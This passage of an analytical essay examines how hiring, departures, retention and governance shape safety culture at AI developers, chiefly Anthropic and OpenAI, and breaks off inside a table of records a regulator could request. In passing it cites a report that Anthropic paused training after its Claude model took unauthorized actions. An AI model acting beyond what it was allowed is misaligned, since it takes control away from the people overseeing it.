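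He also says he wants people to like working there, to understand the mission, and to have faith that their colleagues are there for the right reasons. Such trust is valuable, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will report a problem. In Van den Steen's model, people who share beliefs monitor one another less. An engineer who assumes that everyone around her cares about safety may not check whether another team ran its tests.

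### Two accounts of whether the culture has held

Anthropic says it has kept its culture. Amodei claims that the company has done "an extraordinarily good job, even if not perfect" of keeping people together and sincere about the mission. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic had tried to create a race to the top, in which AI companies compete on safety, and that it remained true to its vision. Amodei also wrote that the company had given up revenue and substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

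Safeguards against model theft delayed Anthropic's frontier training by more than a month, according to an EconoTimes headline about the prospectus. That is a long delay when rivals release new models every few weeks. It doesn't settle whether Anthropic has a strong safety culture, though, because a written security rule could have caused the same delay even if staff resented it.

Three former Anthropic employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". On the day of the listing, more than 100 people, including a former Anthropic researcher, protested outside its headquarters. Mowshowitz read the registration statement as making the company sound as normal as possible and playing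 down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

Five sources in a company of 5,300 can't show how common their view is. Former employees may be unusually critical, while current employees with a lot of unvested stock may be reluctant to speak. The registration statement is also hard to interpret, because the company has obvious reasons to reassure investors and the cautious wording may reflect its lawyers' concerns more than its engineers' views. Its public statements about sacrifice deserve the same suspicion, since they help it recruit.

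Some of this disagreement is about the founders' strategy rather than whether the culture has changed. The protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Mowshowitz says this is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and Amodei says that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", although he also says the company would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. If the founders hold these views sincerely, a workforce that fully shared their values would also reject the protesters' demand. The protesters' dispute would then be with the founders' judgment, and better recruiting wouldn't resolve it. Nolan's former employees complain instead that the company has drifted from what it was. Workforce dilution could explain such a drift, but not a strategy that the founders chose themselves.

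Outsiders cannot yet measure how far Anthropic has drifted. They would need to know what share of recruits are committed to safety and how that share has changed, which depends on whom the culture interview rejects and whether it has become easier to pass as hiring sped up. Anthropic could publish the interview's pass rate for each year without revealing anything about individual candidates. It could also ask staff anonymously what they would give up to stop a dangerous launch, and report the answers by year of joining. It would be worrying if recent recruits were willing to give up little. Willingness among early staff to give up a lot would be harder to interpret, because the survey would miss those who had left.

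## Who leaves AI developers, and what their leaving does

People who left OpenAI founded Anthropic. According to Contrary Research, Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela its vice president of safety and policy. Former employees told Nolan that the group did not trust OpenAI's leaders with a technology as powerful as AI. Some said personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also played a part.

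In Schneider's model, people who don't fit a firm leave, but the model doesn't cover what they do next. In this case, the departures changed OpenAI's staff, and people who left founded another company.

### What founders take from their old employer

A spin-off is a company whose founders come from another firm in the same industry. The economists Steven Klepper and Peter Thompson argued that many spin-offs begin with a disagreement, when employees can't persuade management to adopt a strategy they believe in.

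Damon Phillips looked for inherited practices in Silicon Valley law firms from 1946 to 1996. In 2005 he reported that founders were more likely to promote women in their new firms if they came from firms where women had long held leading positions, and less likely if they came from firms that had kept women in junior positions. In 2002 he had found that taking staff and routines from a parent firm improved the new firm's chances of survival and worsened the parent's.

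Phillips's results suggest that Anthropic's founders probably took methods from OpenAI as well as objections to it. Dario Amodei had helped lead the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models that showed how much a model could improve with size. Anthropic then trained ever-larger models of its own. The founders rejected OpenAI's leadership but kept much of its method, which may be why some of their critics see little difference between the companies.

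Concern about safety remained at OpenAI after the split. In 2023 the company created a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and according to Lawfare it publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power. Either some worried employees had stayed, or the company had recruited more.

### OpenAI's safety staff in 2024

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it almost at once. According to Fortune (2024), Leike said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research. Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, had led the board's failed attempt to fire Altman the previous November. Gretchen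 Krueger, a policy researcher who also announced her departure in May 2024, suggested that OpenAI was sowing divisions among its people, according to another Fortune report (2024).

Other departures that year are harder to interpret. John Schulman, another co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August to focus on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), but said OpenAI had supported such work. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for very advanced AI, left in October wanting more freedom to publish. Lilian Weng, who led a safety team, left in November and later joined a start-up.

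Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April, estimated that about 30 people there had worked on the long-term safety of very advanced AI, and that about 16 remained by August. He is a critic of the company, and the total depends on whom one counts. But his estimate is more informative than any single resignation because it covers a whole group, including people who left quietly.

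For years, OpenAI had also given departing staff a strong reason to leave quietly. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that it asked them to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that his equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

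Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Piper then published company documents, signed by executives including Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over that equity. Within days OpenAI dropped the non-criticism clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. It also promised not to cancel vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his.

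The agreements make OpenAI's earlier departures hard to interpret. Someone who left in 2022 and gave no reason may have had no complaints, or may have kept quiet about them to protect a large shareholding.

### A resignation two months before the shares vested

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was different because he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, rather than on a safety team. He was 27 and had done this work for three years, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he criticized them for different reasons. He said OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood this but were caught in a race because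 they believed no rival would be as responsible.

Coxon told Mills that his Anthropic equity would have started to vest after six months, so he left two months too early to receive any. That makes it easier to believe he was sincere, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared it would, because companies in a race come under pressure to skip steps. His resignation is therefore evidence only of what one well-placed person expected.

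Two colleagues agreed with him in public and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) notes that most headlines left out Hubinger's caveat that current models pose little risk. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team, wrote in a personal capacity that at AI developers, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

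If Marks is right, the most concerned people have not all left. His remark also fits workforce dilution, in which the early staff stay worried and rise to senior posts while the company hires many people who worry less. But senior people might worry more because they know more, and the remark is one employee's impression.

Coxon does not fit neatly into Schneider's model. He had joined Anthropic for its reputation for safety and shared its staff's beliefs about the danger, but he disagreed about what people with those beliefs should do. An interviewer looking for concern about catastrophe would have been right to approve him, yet he left within four months.

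### Do exits strengthen a culture or thin it out?

If people who don't fit in leave, as Schneider predicted, a lab's culture should become more entrenched, which would help founders who care about safety. But the people who care most about safety can also be the first to find a compromise intolerable and leave, which lowers the average concern among those who stay. The two patterns should look different in a lab's personnel records.

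| | Misfits leave | The most committed leave first |
|---|---|---|
| By team | Safety teams lose a smaller share of their staff than other teams | Safety teams lose a larger share |
| By tenure | Most departures come in the first year or two, as people find they don't fit | Long-serving staff leave too, often soon after a decision they opposed |
| People who stay | Care more about safety than those who left | Care less |

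OpenAI in 2024 looks like the second pattern. According to Kokotajlo's figures, nearly half of one group of safety staff left within months. The best available estimate for OpenAI as a whole implies it was losing about 18% of its recent hires a year. Several of those who left had been there a long time, and two were co-founders.

Schneider's model, in which misfits leave, still seems to fit, since by 2024 the safety staff had become the misfits. But this makes the model less reassuring, because the culture could then become fixed around the values of the people who replaced the founders' allies.

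Where departing employees go also matters. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 employees, 300 of them safety-committed, and 100 committed people move from the first lab to the second. The committed share falls to 22% at the first and rises to 36% at the second, though nobody has changed their mind. If one careless lab can cause a disaster, the first lab's loss matters more than the second lab's gain. If the leading lab sets the standard for the others and the second lab is the leader, the move could make the world safer.

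Long-serving staff can also leave over something other than safety, as some did at Google DeepMind. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a former engineer who said that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". The Stanford researchers suspected similar disenchantment among long-serving staff when a start-up changed its employment blueprint. But rivals also offered DeepMind's staff cash, and shares that might soon be worth a great deal, and DeepMind had made it harder to publish research.

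DeepMind's losses can also sound worse than they are. The data firm Zeki found that 13 of the 29 people named on the paper about AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, had left the company. Over the five years since the paper appeared, that is about 11% a year, not far above the roughly 9% that the investment firm SignalFire gives for engineers at large technology companies in its 2026 report on tech talent.

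### What the retention figures show

Two firms have tried to measure how well AI developers keep their staff. SignalFire uses a database of people's careers. According to Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025), SignalFire's figure is the share of employees hired at least two years earlier who were still at the company at the end of their second year. Zeki counts how many researchers and advanced engineers join a company for each one who leaves. Its analysis covers 20,900 people at ten companies and excludes managers, sales staff and other non-technical employees.

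| Developer | Still there after two years (SignalFire, 2025) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

Zeki's ratio of arrivals to departures makes fast-growing companies look better at keeping staff. A company of constant size always has one arrival per departure, however loyal its staff. Subtracting one from the ratio and dividing the company's growth rate by the result removes most of this effect and gives departures as a share of staff at the start of the year. Zeki says research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI since 2022. If 2025 was typical, departures were about 7% of starting staff at Anthropic (152/21) and 21% at OpenAI (97/4.7).

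SignalFire's figures also suggest that Anthropic loses people more slowly than OpenAI. Anthropic kept 80% of its people for two years, which means losing about 11% a year, while OpenAI kept 67%, which means losing about 18% a year. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was about eleven to one (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*).

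Anthropic's lead over DeepMind in the first column means very little. By definition, the 80% covers only people who had joined by about the spring of 2023, when Anthropic had fewer than 300 employees by The Information's count. With 200 people, chance could easily move the figure by five points. According to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025), the newer labs are also too small and too young for their retention to be easy to judge.

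Anthropic's recruiters attribute its high retention to its mission. Nick Lewis, who leads recruiting for its sales and related teams, speaks for the company in SignalFire's admiring article *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), which says that most employees stay because they believe in what they are building. Some surely do, but employees' unvested equity was also rising very fast in value, and low turnover alone doesn't show whether they stayed for the mission or to wait for their shares to vest.

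Low turnover also means that departures can't have strengthened Anthropic's culture much. If 7% of a staff leaves in a year, 93% stays, including most of the people who don't fit. Suppose a lab of 1,000 people, half of them committed, grows by 115% in a year, and 40% of its hires are committed. At the end of the year, 46% of the staff are committed if all 70 leavers were uncommitted, and 43% if all 70 were committed. At that rate of growth, a founder should worry much more about whom the lab hires than about who quits.

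These figures show that OpenAI has lost people faster than Anthropic. But none of them separates safety staff from other staff or records how long leavers had worked at the company, so they can't show which pattern holds at Anthropic.

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 has so far added almost nothing to departures. Palazzolo published *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day trading began. A week later, a Chinese news item from Sina, *Anthropic刚上市就遭 “失血”！Claude Code核心再传跳槽OpenAI* (2026), described the company as losing blood. It named one engineer, Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team, who had announced that he was leaving, and an account on X said he was going to OpenAI. A company of 5,300 that loses 7 to 11% of its staff a year would lose about 15 to 25 people in any two weeks. Most employees also can't yet sell most of their shares. If the listing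 does cause people to leave, they will probably do so in 2027, as the restrictions on selling end.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* is the classic account of what leaving does to an organization. People who are unhappy with an organization can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Economists had mostly assumed that exit makes organizations better, because a firm that loses customers has to improve.

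Hirschman had seen competition from trucks fail to improve Nigeria's poor state railway. The customers who cared most about good service, and who would have complained most effectively, switched to trucks. Losing them didn't force the railway to improve because it could count on public money to cover its losses, and nobody was left to press it to do better.

The same could happen at an AI lab. If it has plenty of applicants and investors, it can replace a safety researcher who quits, and one fewer person will object to the next hurried launch. The harm depends on the post the person held. When Leike and Sutskever left, OpenAI's safety staff lost two leaders with the standing to argue for computing power, and the company soon disbanded their team. Coxon, who left Anthropic, had been one of several thousand employees and had not been responsible for its safety decisions.

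Hirschman also thought that the possibility of exit can strengthen voice, since managers listen more carefully to people who might leave. OpenAI's staff showed this in November 2023, when more than 700 of about 770 threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him, and he was back within days. The threat worked because nearly everyone made it together, and they used it against a board that had just tried to restrain the chief executive. A few dozen safety researchers could not have made a threat of that size. Their strongest threat is to resign individually, which each of them can do only once.

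A researcher who resigns in public uses exit and voice together, whereas the argument so far has assumed that people who leave fall silent. OpenAI's old agreements mattered so much because they required people to give up their voice in order to leave. Their leaving still harmed the safety culture, but they could not speak out in ways that might have helped it.

Hirschman noticed that leaving is a peculiar choice when the organization's output affects everyone. A customer can avoid a bad restaurant by not going back, but a researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone is in as much danger after resigning as before. That gives her a reason to stay and argue, or to keep arguing from outside if she leaves. After leaving, Coxon urged other researchers to call for different conditions, and he spoke at the protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its listing.

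His post had more than 115 million views within days, according to Mills, and it drew public statements from Hubinger and Marks. So his exit seems to have increased voice inside the company, at least briefly, but it's much less clear that it changed what the company did. Human Resources Director's *Anthropic IPO filing flags talent and AI vendor risks for HR leaders* (2026) reports that in October the New York City comptroller, who oversees the city's pension funds, wrote to Anthropic asking it to pause its listing until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. There is no sign that Coxon prompted the letter, and the listing went ahead the next month.

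The 2024 resignations helped produce one definite change, to OpenAI's exit agreements, but they did not bring back the Superalignment team. On this record, a public resignation is better at getting a company to change something embarrassing and easy to fix than something that would slow it down. Resignations may have a larger effect later, through laws or the opinions of recruits and customers, but nobody has measured that.

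An employee's departure hurts a lab's safety culture more if she has authority over launches or budgets, and if her replacement would probably care less about safety. It helps outsiders more if she can tell them something they don't know. A launch reviewer who has stopped dangerous launches should usually stay, unless managers have begun to ignore her. A researcher with little influence who has seen a serious problem covered up has a much stronger case for leaving and saying why, if she can do so lawfully.

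### Famous resignations as a sample

Reporters write about researchers who resign with a warning about extinction, but rarely about those who leave for ordinary reasons. If Anthropic loses 7 to 11% of its staff a year, about 200 people left in the year to September 2026. Only a few became well known for leaving. Besides Coxon, they include Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research and resigned in February. NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) quotes his warning about "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one, so it is uncertain whether he counts as someone who resigned over extinction risk from AI.

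A few resignations can't show that committed people leave faster than others. Suppose 40% of a lab's staff are committed and everyone is equally likely to quit. If 200 people left, about 80 of them would be committed, and the committed share of the remaining staff would still be about 40%. Yet if even a tenth of those 80 explained themselves in public, newspapers would have eight alarming resignations to report.

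But public accounts can also undercount the leavers who were worried. Employees with unvested shares, or with friends still at the company, have reasons not to criticize it when they leave. OpenAI's agreements must have kept some critics quiet before 2024. Outsiders therefore can't correct for press attention just by lowering their count of worried leavers, because they don't know how many worried people said nothing.

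The objection also matters less for some claims than for others. Leike said that his team had struggled to get computing power, and whether that is true doesn't depend on whether he was a typical employee. Kokotajlo's estimate covers a whole group, so it doesn't depend on who became famous, although someone without a quarrel with OpenAI should check it. People who haven't left have raised similar concerns. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automation of AI research. They chose to sign, so they aren't a random sample either, but they far outnumber the people who have resigned in public.

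Companies could settle much of this by publishing how many people leave each year, broken down by team and length of service. The figures would show whether OpenAI's safety staff still quit faster than its other researchers, and whether Anthropic employees who joined before 2023 are leaving now that they are rich. Neither company would have to reveal why any particular person left.

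## Whether culture formed this way has a force of its own

Figures on who quits could show whether cautious people are leaving AI developers, but not whether their leaving matters. A skeptic could accept everything imprinting theory and Schneider's model claim about where a workforce's values come from, and still deny that those values affect what the company does.

1. Founders choose a firm's rules and first staff under pressure from the investors, laws and labor market of their time.
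2. Pay and ownership then determine who joins and who stays.
3. So what the staff value is an effect of structure.
4. So once we know a firm's structure, its culture explains nothing further about its conduct.

If this argument is right, a regulator who worries about an AI lab should study its ownership, pay and rules and ignore what its employees believe. The third step needs a small correction, because investors and laws are outside the firm and so aren't part of its structure. A reductionist (someone who makes this argument) can add them to the list of causes.

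### Founders who face the same conditions

The first premise is partly true, since medical founders in the Stanford study copied universities and computer founders rarely did. But surroundings still leave founders many choices. The founders in the study set up firms in one valley, under the same state's laws, and had very different ideas about how to employ people. Anthropic exists because its founders disagreed with OpenAI's leaders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the danger of AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and is not a fixed chance like a roll of the dice. That is why he thought a new company could reduce it.

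The reductionist can reply that founders' choices have causes too, such as their training and previous employers. That is true, but it doesn't help the reductionist's argument much, because a founder's old job can affect a new company only through what the founder now believes or knows how to do, and neither is part of the new company's structure.

A better reply is that competition removes unprofitable choices, so the firms that survive will end up behaving alike even if their founders started with different ideas. Anthropic, like OpenAI, came to train very large models and hire hundreds of salespeople. But it has also turned down some business. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, quotes the company's explanation that it doesn't make image or video generators because it wants the computing power for research and safety.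 That might just be good business, since a company with limited computing power has to specialize. Amodei's own hope for a race to the top also leaves culture a fairly small role, since competition could push rivals toward responsible practices whatever their leaders value.

The second premise has less support. In Uganda, but not in Mexico, higher advertised pay attracted recruits who were less public-spirited, and the auditors Chatman studied changed their values after they joined their firms. Pay and ownership probably explain some of what a workforce values but leave much unexplained.

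### An effect that is also a cause

Even if structure explained all of it, the last step wouldn't follow. Suppose the percentage of odd test results that engineers report depends on whether the lab has a rule protecting people who report them, and on the percentage of staff who are safety-committed:

reports = 20 + 10 × rule + 0.5 × committed

Here "rule" is 1 if the lab has the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose also that the rule attracts committed people, so they make up 60% of the staff at labs with it and 40% at labs without it. Engineers then report 60% of odd results with the rule and 40% without it.

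The reductionist is right that knowing whether a lab has the rule is enough to predict its reporting perfectly, and a survey of the staff's values would add nothing. But half of the rule's 20-point effect comes from the people it attracts, so if the committed share fell to 40% while the rule stayed in force, reporting would fall from 60% to 50%.

A workforce can change even when nobody has changed the rules. A rival may hire away thirty people, or the engineers may stop worrying after two years without an accident. Managers, however, have mostly structural tools. A lab that wants different staff has to change its hiring test, its pay or its training budget. The objection that culture never changes by itself is therefore fair as a point about what managers can do, but it leaves out changes that nobody planned.

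Structure clearly helps shape culture, but this doesn't establish whether conduct would change if culture alone changed. Hopkins's railway case shows that fines can make drivers care about punctuality. The case leaves open whether drivers who cared less would have driven more slowly under the same fines.

Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel (2007) studied unpaid parking tickets among United Nations diplomats in New York, whose immunity let them ignore fines until late 2002. Diplomats from more corrupt countries generally had more unpaid tickets. Norwegian and Swedish diplomats left almost none unpaid, while Egyptian and Kuwaiti diplomats ran up more than a hundred each per year. Institutions at home had presumably taught the diplomats their habits, but those habits still affected how they parked in a city where the institutions had no authority.

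A reductionist might suspect that the Norwegian foreign ministry punishes diplomats who embarrass it and other ministries don't, so the difference is still one of incentives. Unpaid tickets also fell by about 98% when the city gained the power to punish offenders, which supports the reductionist's view. So culture may matter a great deal where no penalty applies, but a good penalty can still overwhelm it. At an AI lab, we should therefore expect culture to matter most where no procedure applies, as with an odd test result, and least where a rule is clear and managers enforce it.

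### Caution after the rule has gone

If a firm keeps behaving the same way after the structure behind its behavior has changed, something else must be sustaining that behavior. Anthropic may have provided an example in 2026.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the first version, from September 2023, the company committed to pausing if its models were about to reach a new level of capability and it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place first. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that the company dropped this commitment in February 2026.

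Anthropic then stopped or delayed training at least twice. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reported one pause at the start of September. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Amodei announced at the end of November that training of the next generation would start at least six weeks late so that the company could improve the model's security and alignment. He said the delay could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work.

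This looks like caution that lasted after the rule requiring it was gone, but the reductionist has good replies. The rule had never been firm, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. The founders still controlled the company, so the people who could order a pause hadn't changed. Outside pressure had grown, and a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. The delay may even have been profitable, since the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. A founder with a $20 billion stake gained about $1.4 billion on paper.

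The rise in the share price can't have caused a decision that Amodei had already made, though he may have expected investors to approve. A delay that cost shareholders 7% would be much better evidence of a safety culture. The episode shows that a company can pause without a rule requiring it to, but the reason for the pause is uncertain.

A rule that a lab has repealed can no longer reward or punish anyone. It can affect this week's launch only through something that still exists, such as the habits it taught or the people it attracted. A reductionist could also argue that structure still explains the conduct, because a lag is only a delayed effect of the old structure, but calling those habits an effect of past structure means agreeing with imprinting theory.

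A reductionist could more plausibly argue that such lags are short. Behavior at the Korean shipyard Hopkins describes reportedly changed as soon as a manager lost his job. Fast hiring would shorten the lag further, unless existing staff teach newcomers the old habits.

### Swapping the founders, the pay and the staff

The worried lab and the unworried lab had the same charter, pay, regulators and internal rules for ten years. If engineers at the worried lab still report more odd results, changing one factor at a time would show why.

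If the founders were exchanged overnight and reporting at the worried lab collapsed within weeks, the founders had been maintaining it in person. If reporting continued unchanged for years, the staff must be keeping up the habit themselves. Founder deaths, which Kim and Kim studied, are the closest real-life equivalent. To learn about safety, researchers could compare injury records, which many American employers have to keep, before and after a founder's death. But a death also changes the structure, because heirs inherit the shares, and at Anthropic a founder who dies drops out of the group that votes the founders' special share.

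The labs already pay alike, so exchanging their pay would do nothing. The worried lab could instead introduce large bonuses for early launches and keep all its staff. If the same engineers then reported fewer odd results, incentives would have changed their conduct without sorting. Lazear used this logic when he compared the same windshield installers under two kinds of pay.

Clare Leaver, Owen Ozier and colleagues (2021) studied primary school teachers in Rwanda to separate a contract's effect on who applies from its effect on how people work. They advertised performance pay in some areas and fixed pay in others. After schools had hired their teachers, the researchers unexpectedly reassigned the contracts by lottery, so some teachers who had applied for fixed pay got performance pay and vice versa. By the second year, performance pay had raised pupils' learning by 0.16 standard deviations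 through teachers' effort, and by 0.20 including its effect on who applied. Most of the gain therefore came from incentives, which fits the reductionist view, though pupils' test scores are much easier to reward than caution.

A lab could try something similar with its launch reviewers. After hiring them, it could pick half by lottery, replace their unvested shares with Lazear's government bonds, and count how often each group asked for more tests. If the two groups behaved alike, the shares probably weren't distorting their judgment. But the reviewers would know which group they were in, and might be more careful than usual.

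The last exchange swaps the staff and leaves the founders and rules in place. If high reporting moves with the engineers to the unworried lab, it depended on the people. Researchers approximate this by following people who change employers. Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar (2003) tracked top managers who moved between large American companies and found that they seemed to take a personal style with them, such as how readily they bought other firms. But boards may have hired them for that style, which would make the managers look more influential than they were. A study of engineers who leave OpenAI for Anthropic would have the same problem, because they may already have been unusually cautious. Engineers who have to move because their lab has closed would make a better sample.

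A new engineer who becomes more careful on her first day is probably following a rule, but if the change takes a year, she is probably learning from colleagues. To test for learning, a lab could randomly assign new engineers to careful and hurried teams under the same rules, then move them all to a third team. If those from the careful teams remained more careful, the difference would be hard to explain by rules, pay or hiring.

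### Founders' intentions on paper

Founders sometimes write their values into a company's legal arrangements. A reductionist will count these arrangements as structure, while an opponent will say they show that values shape structure. Both are right, so it is more useful to ask whether the arrangements still work after the people who wrote them are gone.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation is the weakest of its arrangements. It allows directors to put the public interest ahead of profit, but as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges, it doesn't make them accountable to the public or give them a reason to put the public first. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public interest. The company's stated purpose, quoted in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic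 Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". A future board that expected faster progress to cure diseases could sincerely read this as an instruction to develop AI faster. Experts similarly told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

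The Trust is a more serious attempt to make the founders' intentions last. It chooses four of the seven directors, and its trustees choose their own successors. It doesn't grow, so fast hiring can't dilute it, and the trustees have no shares to protect. But of the five trustees Anthropic named in 2023, only the chair, Neil Shah, was still there in October 2026, when 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report, listed the members. The first five included Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. The other members now are a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a physicist, and one seat is empty. They may be just as cautious as their predecessors, and perhaps better at dealing with governments. Still, the Trust has lost people faster than the company has, and no rule made public requires a new trustee to share the founders' fears.

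Formal power also depends on people using it. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post from just before the listing, loops (2026) notes that one of the Trust's directors resigned in May and that the Trust still hadn't replaced him by October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by stockholders, with the chief executive breaking ties, so for several months the Trust lacked the majority it was entitled to.

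The Trust can also be dissolved if all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders agree, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Any one founder can therefore block the dissolution, which is decent protection unless the founders are unanimous. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over, for example, whether to delay a model for more tests.

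Employees may also influence who sits on the board. 凤凰网 reports that if a board committee refuses to approve the Trust's choice for one of its four seats, the staff vote on it. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters story, adds that Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the company's president, sits on that committee. Without that seat, the Trust's choices would fill only three of the board's seven seats. So a safeguard that looks purely structural could depend on what the staff believe, and most of them are recent hires. This seems to be the clearest case in which workforce dilution could weaken a formal protection without anyone rewriting it.

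The founders' voting power can expire. Ya Libnan reports that a founder can lose membership of the voting group by quitting, dying or selling too many shares, and that the group's special share begins to lapse when two or fewer founders or successors remain. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that if most of the founders can't agree, their votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders. KSL reports that after the founders' share has gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so an impatient investor couldn't replace them all at once. Staggered terms would slow the replacement of a careless board as much as that of a careful one.

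The Responsible Scaling Policy was easier to change than any of this. Anthropic (2026) says it wanted the first version to be an "internal forcing function" that would make clear to a large and growing organization that safeguards were a condition of launching. This is a sensible answer to dilution of the culture, because even a salesperson who never thinks about catastrophe has to wait for the safeguards. The company says the policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

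The founders were still in charge when Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, so turnover at the top can't explain the change. Anthropic said it did so because tests of dangerous abilities had turned out to be ambiguous, governments had acted slowly, and a developer that stopped alone would fall behind less careful ones. Williams and Freund largely accept these reasons, but add that the old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could mean a costly pause. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026. Many of the changes may be minor, but a policy that Anthropic can revise every few weeks mostly records what the company currently thinks.

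People had also believed that the policy was stricter than it was. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that Anthropic employees never described the policy as conditional on what other companies did, although the text contained the escape clause. While that belief lasted, it probably restrained the company more than the wording did. The reductionist would be partly right to call this restraint an incentive, based on fear of embarrassment, but the incentive came from what people believed about the rule.

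OpenAI's history supports both sides. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful, like-minded project that comes close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI decides for itself which projects qualify, and outsiders have no obvious way to enforce the promise. Its nonprofit parent had much firmer control over the business on paper, because the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive. But the board's attempt to do so in November 2023 failed when the staff threatened to leave, which fits Hobart's (2026) general point in *Understanding Anthropic* that a company consists of people, and "it's hard to make them do things they don't want to do".

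Later events at OpenAI support the case for structure. In December 2024, after most of its founders had left, OpenAI proposed a reorganization that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. When it reorganized that October, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the business. Part of the founders' design thus outlasted most of the founders, even though the company's leaders had wanted to change it. It lasted because officials outside the company could object, which nobody could do when Anthropic revised its scaling policy. Still, the power they preserved will restrain the business only if future directors want to use it.

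### What a board or regulator could ask for

If culture matters in situations the rules don't cover, and depends on who works at a lab and what they teach one another, outsiders have a reason to ask for personnel records as well as safety policies. They could get some information from each measure below, though a company could distort any of them.

| Ask for | It could reveal | How a company could game it |
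|---|---|---|
| Length of service, by team | Whether enough experienced staff remain to teach newcomers | Count years at companies it has bought; use contractors, who don't appear |
| Exit rates, by team and year of joining | Whether safety staff or early staff leave faster | Move people to other teams before they quit; merge or rename teams |
| Launches that a safety review delayed or changed | Whether the review still decides anything | Announce an early date, then "delay" to the real one |
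| Reviewers' shares and bonuses | Whether stopping a launch costs them money | Reward fast reviewers with promotions instead |
| Progress on published safety goals | Whether the company keeps its promises | Set easy goals and drop hard ones |

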